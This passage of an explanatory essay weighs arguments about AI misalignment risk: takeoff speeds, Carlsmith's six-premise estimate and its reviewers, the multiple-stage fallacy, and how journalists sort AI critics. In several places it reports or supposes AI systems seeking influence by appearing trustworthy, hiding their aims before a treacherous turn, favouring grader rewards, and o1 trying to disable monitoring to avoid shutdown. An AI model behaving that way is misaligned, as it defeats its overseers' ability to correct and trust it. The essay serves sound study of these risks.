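Christiano gives two arguments for misalignment risk without a fast takeoff in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first is that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes, or by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. AI trained to reduce the reports would get better at both. At first people would notice and choose better measures, but as the systems became more complicated, noticing problems and choosing measures would also require AI trained on something measurable. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, so they would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

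Christiano's second reason is that training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well would gain it influence. If people then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy, they would be rewarding the appearance of trustworthiness. These systems might do useful work for years. Then a war or a cyberattack could make many of them fail at once, after people had come to depend on them too heavily to recover.

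In the experiment on OpenAI's o3 described earlier, later versions increasingly favoured what their grader would reward. This fits the first account better than the second, because favouring what a grader rewards is different from seeking power. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers.

Neither account needs one system to leap ahead of the rest. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people couldn't simply undo a gradual change. Once they have delegated the world's work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems together could stop them from trying. He thinks speed makes things worse, but writes that he is scared "even if we have several years". He also isn't certain that takeoff will be slow, and still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky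 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that removing almost any single factor from his account would still leave some risk.

### Would slow progress let people correct mistakes?

With a slow takeoff, researchers could experiment on AI systems almost as capable as the dangerous ones. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this case, though its authors aren't fully convinced by it. Governments, which tend to regulate after something has happened, would have time to respond. Developers could also use each generation of AI to help align the next, which works best if the next is only a little more capable.

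Progress can leave too little time to react even without a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of ordinary progress arrive at once. Chess programs, for example, gained a little over five years' worth in 2007. A large enough discontinuity would make it more likely that everything depended on a single release, but continuous progress could also be too fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still dangerously steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and goes well beyond human ability within another year.

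Yudkowsky doubts that a smooth rise in ability would produce a smooth series of warnings. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on Christiano's essay about takeoff speeds and the debate that followed, he imagines an AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant. It would do nothing suspicious because it would expect to get caught. A slightly better AI, sure that it could hide everything, would act. Yudkowsky thinks that even if the operators saw the danger coming, they wouldn't manage to align the system, and that if they stopped, somebody else would go ahead. He also doubts that a visible crisis would make governments act sensibly, and cites their slowness in building vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic.

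His example about hiding requires AI to become good at deception before people have caught enough bad attempts to learn from them. This is possible, but it becomes less likely the longer the bad attempts go on. His claim that the operators would fail to fix the problem depends mainly on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, people will manage it even in a fast takeoff. If it is impossible with anything like today's methods, ten more years of those methods won't help. Speed matters most if alignment is hard but can be solved through repeated attempts.

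Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are modest evidence for that middle case. The company could reproduce the misbehaviour, which became less common in its newer models but didn't disappear.

### A slow takeoff can begin sooner

A slow takeoff, despite its name, can mean that AI transforms the world earlier. Christiano's essay describes it as AI having "a larger impact on the world, sooner". By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If the first one-year doubling came in 2036, a slow takeoff would require growth to average about 19% a year for four years, starting no later than the beginning of 2032. If a fast takeoff ended on the same date, 2035 could look quite ordinary. Yudkowsky expects something like this, with growth staying near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

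Yudkowsky objects that "sooner" is misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. The impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but not necessarily sooner from today. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far away, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

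Some people think that starting early could make takeoff slower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that many at the company consider early arrival and slow takeoff the safest combination, according to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff*. The main reason is compute overhang, a stock of computing power that AI developers haven't yet used. If chips keep improving while developers hold back, the next big training run can use all the extra power at once, and AI capabilities may jump.

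One reader of that essay objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff. Another guessed that hardware and better methods contribute about equally to progress, so that pausing for six months now would lose about three months during takeoff. A third thought that a month during takeoff was worth ten beforehand for alignment research. Neither guess was based on a measurement, but if both were right, the pause would gain six months of today's research and lose the equivalent of thirty. The pause would come out ahead if a month during takeoff were worth less than two months now.

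### Risk that rises with ability

The risk could also grow simply because AI becomes more capable, however long that takes. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable systems can do more reasoning that people can't read, so they are more likely to deceive their developers without anyone detecting it or training it out. People will also use them more, check them less, and give them more access to important systems. And a more capable AI that did turn against its developers would be more likely to succeed.

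Redwood Research roughly estimates the danger at three levels of AI capability, expressed as an equivalent chance of AI taking over. The estimate is 0.25% for AI that makes AI research three times as fast, about 5% for AI that makes it ten times as fast, and 25% for AI just capable enough to automate it fully. These are guesses by people who study the problem, and they assume a developer that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, which would put the company below the first level if the two measures are comparable.

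The numbers are tied to levels of ability, not to dates. A developer that took twenty years to get from the first level to the last would pass through the same levels as one that took six months, but would have far more opportunity to reduce the risk. Redwood Research expects that AI capable of serious deception will probably appear well before the overall danger is large. People can make more use of that interval the longer it lasts, but a fast takeoff could shrink it to weeks.

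### One year, ten years or fifty

If takeoff lasts one year, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale, much of the early argument still applies. A developer with a six-month lead would be half a takeoff ahead of its rivals. Most legislatures would struggle to pass a law in time. Researchers might see only two or three generations of models, so they would have to rely on AI for much of the safety work before they knew whether they could trust it. The main difference from a takeoff lasting days is that people would know it was happening and could try to stop it.

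If takeoff lasted ten years, the same six-month lead would be a twentieth of it. A single system could still overpower everyone if its developer used the lead to pull further ahead, but that would no longer be the obvious outcome. Researchers could try another method when one failed, perhaps many times. The risk would then depend mainly on whether this trial and error can solve alignment, and on whether developers facing competition would wait until it did. Christiano's two accounts fit this case best, since both need years in which AI is useful enough for people to hand over control.

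If takeoff lasts fifty years, the early argument loses most of the support it drew from speed. A treacherous turn would require successive generations of AI to hide their aims for decades, with too few getting caught to alarm people. Gradual loss of control remains possible, particularly if each accident starts a political fight and some countries ban the technology while others race ahead. But Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying and other familiar failures of institutions, which people have sometimes managed to reform. An argument that the result would be an existential catastrophe must show that people would pass the point where reform was still possible, despite having half a century to notice the problem.

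## How do the probabilities of separate claims combine?

Someone who has split a prediction about AI into separate claims may still want one number at the end, such as the chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2040, turns out misaligned and takes control. The chain rule of probability gives that number. For three claims A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Every factor except P(A) is a conditional probability. If each of five claims is 80% likely given the ones before it, all five together are only 33% likely. People who bundle claims in effect set every factor after P(A) to 100%, as the columnist did in going from a quick tax return to a disobedient superintelligence.

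Multiplying unconditional estimates usually gives a wrong answer. In the earlier cricket example, rain had a 5% chance of stopping tomorrow's match, or 60% if tomorrow was wet, so the chance of a wet day is one in twelve. Multiplying one twelfth by 60% gives the correct answer, 5%. Using the unconditional 5% instead of the 60% gives about 0.4%, which is too low because it counts the low chance of rain twice.

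Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2040, and a 10% chance that it will have caused a catastrophe by then. Their chance of both is 10%. Multiplying the two figures to get 5% is an easy mistake, but the 10% already accounts for the possibility that superintelligence won't exist by 2040. If it does exist by then, they think the chance that it will have caused a catastrophe is 20%.

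Multiplying the probabilities of two claims gives too high an answer when the truth of one makes the other less likely. A forecaster might give 30% to AGI by 2030 and 40% to researchers solving alignment before AGI arrives, whenever that is. The product is 12%. But if AGI came by 2030, researchers would have had little time, and the forecaster might then put their chance of success at 15%. The probability of both claims would then be 30% times 15%, or 4.5%.

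### Six premises and a total of 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applies the chain rule to the argument that misaligned AI will take power from people. The argument is about AI systems that make plans in pursuit of goals, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as scientific research or persuasion. All the premises concern what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

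| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
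| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He has doubts about the second premise because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without any of them planning strategically. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to come first, giving people a chance to respond. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which falls far short of what the fifth premise claims, though he thinks a world with that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

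Treating the first premise, about timing, as certain would only raise the risk from 5% to 8%. The two premises at 40% matter more, since raising both to 57% would double the total. Carlsmith found that low and high guesses for the premises could produce totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%.

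An appendix reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The 35% is the probability that alignment is hard. It was 40% in the longer version, and is lower here because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. Carlsmith didn't state the probability that alignment is hard without those incentives, but the other figures imply 15%. Strong incentives have a probability of 80%, and 80% of 40% plus 20% of 15% is 35%. The same claim can therefore have very different probabilities under different conditions.

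### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, invited reviews of the report and published twelve. Seven reviewers gave a total below 5%, and five gave a total above 5%. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was over 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This table compares five of the reviewers with Carlsmith. Those not yet mentioned are the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project.

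| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Great damage | 5. Humans lose power | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
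| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's combined probability is tiny, even though he gave the technology a higher chance of arriving than Carlsmith did. This is mostly because he put the chance that alignment is hard at 0.1% and the chance that humans lose power at 0.5%. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humans would lose power permanently.

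Wallace and the engineer both put the risk at 2%, but they disagreed about nearly all the claims behind that number. Wallace doubted that powerful AI systems would exist by 2070, but thought that if they did and alignment was hard, terrible damage was almost certain. The engineer was fairly sure the systems would exist, but expected people to learn from early warnings before the damage grew large. Assuming the systems can be built, Wallace's answers imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's about 2.5%. New evidence that powerful AI is coming soon should therefore raise Wallace's estimate far more than the engineer's.

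Lifland's overall probability is six times Carlsmith's, though none of his probabilities for the individual premises is more than twice Carlsmith's. Two are the same and four are moderately higher, and multiplying the four higher ones together produces the gap. People can therefore find each other's estimate for every premise reasonable and still reach very different overall probabilities.

### Gaps that a percentage can hide

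Katja Grace's 2022 outline of the argument, written for AI Impacts, has three steps and gives no percentages. First, if people build superhuman AI, any given system will probably be goal-directed. Second, if it is, the outcome it pursues will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, they will probably take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power. The outline assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI, so it leaves out Carlsmith's premise about timing and mostly covers his second to fifth premises.

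Grace's first objection is that "goal-directed" may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. A robot that tidied a house by following a huge number of fixed rules would have a goal in a loose sense, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to get houses tidied. A system that took every opportunity to advance its goal would look for them, and would also seek power. Companies' need for useful products makes the loose kind of goal-directedness likely, but only the stricter kind makes almost any goal dangerous. A forecaster who gives the first step 90% with the tidying robot in mind, and the next step 90% with the stricter kind of system in mind, can't multiply them to get 81%, because P(B given A) has to use the same A as P(A).

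Other gaps are questions of degree. AI trained on human examples might learn values slightly different from ours, but people's values also differ from one another's, so the question is how close the AI's values need to be. Grace points out that AI learned to generate convincing human faces without omitting features such as noses. It might learn values about as well, unless training happens to create a system that only pretends to have them. An AI might also care only about the near future, like someone trying to win a timed chess game, who has no reason to spend that time gathering resources for later games.

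Grace also doubts that being cleverer than a person is enough to overpower humanity, because human power comes largely from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. AI systems might begin without property, legal rights or anyone's trust. But Grace guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and coordinating with one another, so these obstacles may only delay the danger.

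She objects that the argument as a whole proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that aren't quite humanity's, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet few people expect them to end civilisation. If that is because corporations consist of people, or aren't clever or consistent enough, then the argument about AI needs the premise that AI differs in that respect, and that premise would need a probability as well.

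Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but said she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. For each gap in the argument, she had described a future in which people avoided disaster because of that gap. One reader, who put the chance of disaster at 80%, replied that anyone who listed the obstacles to each of those futures might well come to think disaster overwhelmingly likely. Grace treated catastrophe as the outcome that needed many things to happen, while the reader treated survival that way.

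### The multiple-stage fallacy

That difference is central to an objection to Carlsmith's whole method. Yudkowsky thinks people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about 2% overall.

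By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. The original 2% may have been a sensible forecast, since Trump surprised many people. The clearer mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

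Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's fuller diagnosis, which includes three errors. People may not condition the later probabilities on the earlier stages having happened, or may adjust them too little for how surprising that world would be. They may overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose moderate percentages, so each extra stage lowers the product.

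A simple model shows how much the adjustment can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, AI has a 90% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage and, if it does, an 80% chance of taking over. In a careful world, those chances are 40% and 10%. The overall chance of the damage is then 65%, the same as in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The damage is more likely in a careless world, so if it happens, the world is probably careless. The chance of takeover given the damage is therefore about 58%, and the chance of both is 38%. Simply averaging 80% and 10% would put the chance of takeover given the damage at 45%, and the chance of both at only 29%.

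Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that if a cautious forecaster gives about 50% to each of n stages, the combined probability is about 1/2ⁿ whatever the subject. Six stages give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it reflects the multi-stage format more than the evidence.

Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick answers for the six premises multiplied to 69%, so using more stages lowered even his estimate by eight points. That drop is much smaller than the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5%. Soares expected powerful AI sooner, thought companies would deploy systems with obvious problems, and doubted that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would stop short of killing everyone. The format may have made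 Carlsmith too cautious, but it can't explain the whole gap unless he privately shared most of Soares's views.

The reviewers' numbers are some evidence of a problem with the format. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. A group of superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, later assessed the same premises. The medians of their answers multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The second pair of figures can differ even when everyone reasons well, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of each person's product. For example, three forecasters might answer 90% and 40%, 40% and 90%, and 40% and 40% on two successive claims. The median on each claim is 40%, and these medians multiply to 16%, but two of the three forecasters put the chance of both claims at 36%, so the median for both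 is 36%.

### Can a forecaster avoid the problem?

Yudkowsky advises against ever multiplying the probabilities of stages in this way. He criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman disagreed, replying that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and could find no other plausible route to revival. He added that businesses use the same method to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and that it works much better than guessing the final figure. This defence is fair where a business has data on each step, but nobody has such data for AI takeovers. Kaufman also concedes that it's hard to imagine several surprising events and then fully adjust to them.

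Carlsmith replies to Soares that some predictions do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you've won the lottery. Anyone would be right to multiply the probabilities in that case. The skill lies in dividing a claim where its real uncertainties are and making shared causes, such as human incompetence, explicit. In a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. He didn't think that catastrophes outside his premises came close to half the total risk. He had some sympathy with Soares's view of the trillion-dollar damage, and had been considering revising his fifth premise to link such damage more closely to a complete takeover.

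Soares wanted forecasters to break survival down into stages as well. He offered a mock argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying their probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive even if some of these conditions failed. If they had even a 50% chance in the other 77.5% of cases, the total chance of survival would rise to about 61%. So the mock argument leaves out other routes to the same outcome, which is the weakness Soares found in Carlsmith's argument.

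*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses "conjunctive" for models like Carlsmith's, where everything on a list must happen, and "disjunctive" for ones like Soares's, where any one item is enough. The risk from a disjunctive list is 100% minus the product of the chances that each item doesn't happen. With three independent routes to disaster at 20% each, the risk is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With six it is 74%. Someone who wants a high estimate can therefore keep adding routes, just as someone who wants a low one can keep adding stages to a conjunctive list. A forecaster can guard against both by also estimating the total directly and, if the two answers differ, looking for the reason.

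### From 20% to 44%

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists separate estimates rather than a chain of premises, so the reader has to work out how they fit together. Several of them depend on a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives an additional 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential.

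The 30% applies only to the 80% of cases in which the AIs haven't eliminated humanity. The chance of either outcome is therefore

20% + (80% × 30%) = 20% + 24% = 44%.

Adding 20% and 30% to get 50% would be wrong, because it applies the 30% to futures in which everyone is already dead. Alexander doesn't give the 44% figure himself, and he uses 20% as his p(doom). Someone who agreed with every item on his list could honestly report either 20% or 44%, depending on whether they took "doom" to mean elimination or any permanent loss of human potential.

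The extra 24 points in the wider figure also cover outcomes other than misalignment, including AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, and a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. Quoting 44% as the risk of AI turning against people would overstate that risk, because the figure includes deaths and dictatorships that people deliberately caused.

Both totals are conditional on AI reaching the point of no return. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching it by 2060. Multiplying by 44% gives a 26% chance of catastrophe from AI that reaches it by then, but only if the risk is the same whenever AI reaches it. Alexander thinks that longer timelines make successful alignment more likely, so AI that reached it early would be more dangerous than average and 26% would be too low. The 20% also assumes that companies keep up their current safety efforts. If they did only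 what ordinary business incentives encouraged, he would raise it to 50%.

Alexander didn't just multiply probabilities to account for a possible pause in AI development. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in time. He made his 20% risk estimate before he considered a pause realistic, and reducing it by 40% would give 12%. That would be right only if a pause removed the danger entirely and was equally likely whether or not people would have coped without one. He thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger and is more likely in worlds where people would have coped better anyway. He therefore puts the risk a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% with the possibility of one, and rounds both to 20%.

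### Early AGI and fast diffusion

Alexander also estimates when AI will reach various abilities. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Apart from the first row, the figures below are in years after AGI.

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI exists | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No estimate |
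| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |
| AI passes the point of no return | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

One reader took the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 to mean a 25% chance that employment in knowledge work would collapse by the end of that year, and offered to bet against it at three to one. That reader had left out diffusion, which has its own estimate in the table. Another commenter multiplied the two estimates. A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 times a 25% chance of diffusion within three years gives about a 6% chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030.

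The multiplication is valid only if the two events are independent, meaning that AGI arriving early doesn't change the chance of fast diffusion. Alexander's 25% for diffusion is an average over every date at which AGI might arrive. The chain rule uses the chance of fast diffusion assuming AGI arrives by 2027, which he doesn't list. The two 25% figures are compatible with any chance of both events happening from zero, if early AGI always spreads slowly, to 25%, if it always spreads fast.

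Early AGI could make fast diffusion either more or less likely. Alexander thinks that AGI might come early because AI speeds up its own development, and that diffusion might be quick because AI handles its own installation. An AI good at one of these tasks might well be good at the other. If early AGI raised the chance of fast diffusion to 40%, the combined probability would be 10%. But companies and regulators would have had little time to prepare for AGI in 2027. If that cut the chance of fast diffusion to 10%, the combined probability would be 2.5%.

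The commenter's sum also leaves out some routes to the same result, such as AGI in 2028 followed by diffusion in under two years, but these matter less here. Alexander's estimates put about a 25% chance on AGI arriving in the seven years from 2028 to 2034, or between three and four percentage points a year. If diffusion had a 15% chance of taking under two years, AGI in 2028 would add about half a point to the total.

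## How and why do people run the claims together?

One of Alexander's readers read a date for AGI as a date for mass unemployment. The mistake was easy to catch because Alexander had listed the two estimates separately. But people usually run claims together in ordinary prose, where nobody labels the claims and a writer can move from one to the next within a sentence.

### From silly mistakes to no danger

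In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. One camp holds that AI "is fake and sucks", and the other that it is "real and dangerous". Newton, who belongs to the second camp, describes the first as arguing, roughly, that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, predict text without understanding it, that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, and that these limits are permanent. The first camp concludes that AI companies will probably never earn back what they have spent, and that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever.

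People often support this argument with examples of silly mistakes, such as a model failing to count the r's in "strawberry". Such a mistake shows what one model can't do reliably today, but it's poor evidence about the next model. The psychologist Gary Marcus published problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. Newton reports that by 2023, GPT-4 got them all right. Marcus suggested that companies had trained the newer models on those examples, and that the models still missed slight variations. That was a reasonable suspicion in 2024, but training on published examples can't explain how AI solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

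Even if the mistakes were permanent, AI could still be dangerous. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, was a hazard because it made mistakes. A system that is poor at one task can also be very capable at another. 2026 models fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees, yet some of them have broken into strangers' computer systems.

Some writers treat evidence of a small danger as evidence that there is no large one. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) concludes from an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, that "the real danger from AI is a mundane one". The breach does show that ordinary security failures matter. But calling them *the* real danger implies that there is no larger one, which no breach could show.

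### From a writer's camp to the writer's opinions

Sorting critics into camps can lead people to guess a critic's views on every claim from their view on one. Newton associates the "fake and sucks" view with Marcus, though he admits that Marcus doesn't exactly hold it. Marcus told Newton that powerful AI will arrive, though probably not through generative AI alone, and he wants a dedicated regulator for AI. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus conceded that some of Newton's essay was "dead-on" but thought it one of Newton's worst.

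Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and considers himself a sceptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) by describing the sceptics group by group. For several groups, he asks whether the members think AI is fake or that it sucks, and answers no. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet doubt that more data and computing power will turn language models into AGI, but many in this group expect AI to improve by other means. Some linguists doubt that the models understand language but use them to study it. Critics of AI art fear what it will do to human culture. Teachers worry that students will use AI to avoid thinking, which assumes that AI works well enough to tempt them.

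Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley lists among the "technical" sceptics, counts at least nine groups in Riley's essay. The political scientist David Karpf also fits neither of Newton's camps. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he says that AI is real but that the hype about it is manufactured.

Riley's groups describe the sceptics better than Newton's camps do, but knowing which group someone belongs to still doesn't tell us what they believe about most of the four claims. Someone who doubts that language models can reason may hold any view on whether a more capable AI would obey its makers.

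The name "real and dangerous" also joins two claims that need different evidence. Newton's evidence that AI is real includes ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time, the technology industry's planned spending of $250 billion, and achievements such as restoring the voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS. None of this is evidence that AI is dangerous. Platformer's evidence of danger includes a statement by Amazon's security chief that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million, and a test of OpenAI's model o1. When testers led o1 to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. The attacks on Amazon are misuse and the test is about misalignment, so a reader could be alarmed by one and not the other.

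News reports sort people in the same way. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, lists both Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky as "doomers". Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most advanced AI, and Yudkowsky co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both think the danger is serious, but they disagree about nearly every possible response to it.

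### From a profitable warning to a false one

In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Some commentators called such warnings advertising.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour describes the warnings as "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The implied pitch is that a machine that could wipe out humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so investors should fund it heavily. The danger also gives a company a reason to keep building, since somebody less careful might otherwise build it first.

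A financial interest is a good reason to give a warning less weight, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that the warning is false. Suppose AI companies would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real. Their warnings would then be no evidence of either danger or safety, so someone who had put the risk at 10% before hearing them should still put it at 10% afterwards.

The sales pitch is only part of Seymour's argument. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and separately argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He argues that researchers say a model has a goal because this helps them predict its behaviour, and then mistakenly treat the goal as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

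This argument, unlike the one about profit, is relevant to misalignment risk. Seymour is right that a model doesn't acquire a survival instinct because a researcher uses the word "goal". But a system can be misaligned without an inner life, and experiments can test whether it keeps choosing actions that serve an end its makers didn't intend.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that people assume the makers of AI must know best. The complaint is fair, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an expert on how a civilisation might lose control of it. Ball also presents the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. But the earlier warnings he mentions include Bostrom's 2014 book and those of Stephen Hawking, and neither man was selling a chatbot.

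*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes a similar point at length. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for work on deep learning, worries about catastrophe and isn't affiliated with a major AI company. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed and well before Anthropic did. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry to sell products, but it doesn't show that the worry is correct, since people can sincerely hold a mistaken belief for a long time.

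Everybody in the debate about AI risk can question an opponent's motives, but profiting from a claim doesn't make it false. Alexander mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, the best-known AI scientist to dismiss the danger, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) finds that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. According to eNCA, investors who want faster development accuse the doomers of being a front for companies that hope regulation will crush their rivals.

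Such explanations are also too easy to invent. Alexander's earlier essay *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) invents one for the belief in black holes, which are real. In this mock explanation, physicists imagine stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities.

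The blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the technology critic Paris Marx has called the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" meant to hype AI products. Wennerberg assumes instead that the researchers who warn of it mean what they say, and leaves open the separate question of whether they are right.

### From powerful to hostile

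Wennerberg is less careful when summarising a forecast by the AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes "smart enough to make itself smarter, leading to an uncontrollable intelligence explosion". AI making itself smarter is a matter of takeoff speed, but whether anyone can control the result is a separate question, and calling the explosion "uncontrollable" assumes an answer without arguing for it. Similarly, Reboot, a technology magazine, summarises what people in AI safety believe as the single idea that AI will surpass human reasoning, outpace our comprehension, and pursue goals that make ours worth less. An even shorter version, on a placard from the protest group Stop AI, reads "AI will kill us all".

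These summaries leave out Bostrom's steps about aims. Without them, the argument seems to assume that intelligent things are evil. Readers who know only the short version have good reason to reject it, and may reject the full version too.

### Pinker and Alexander

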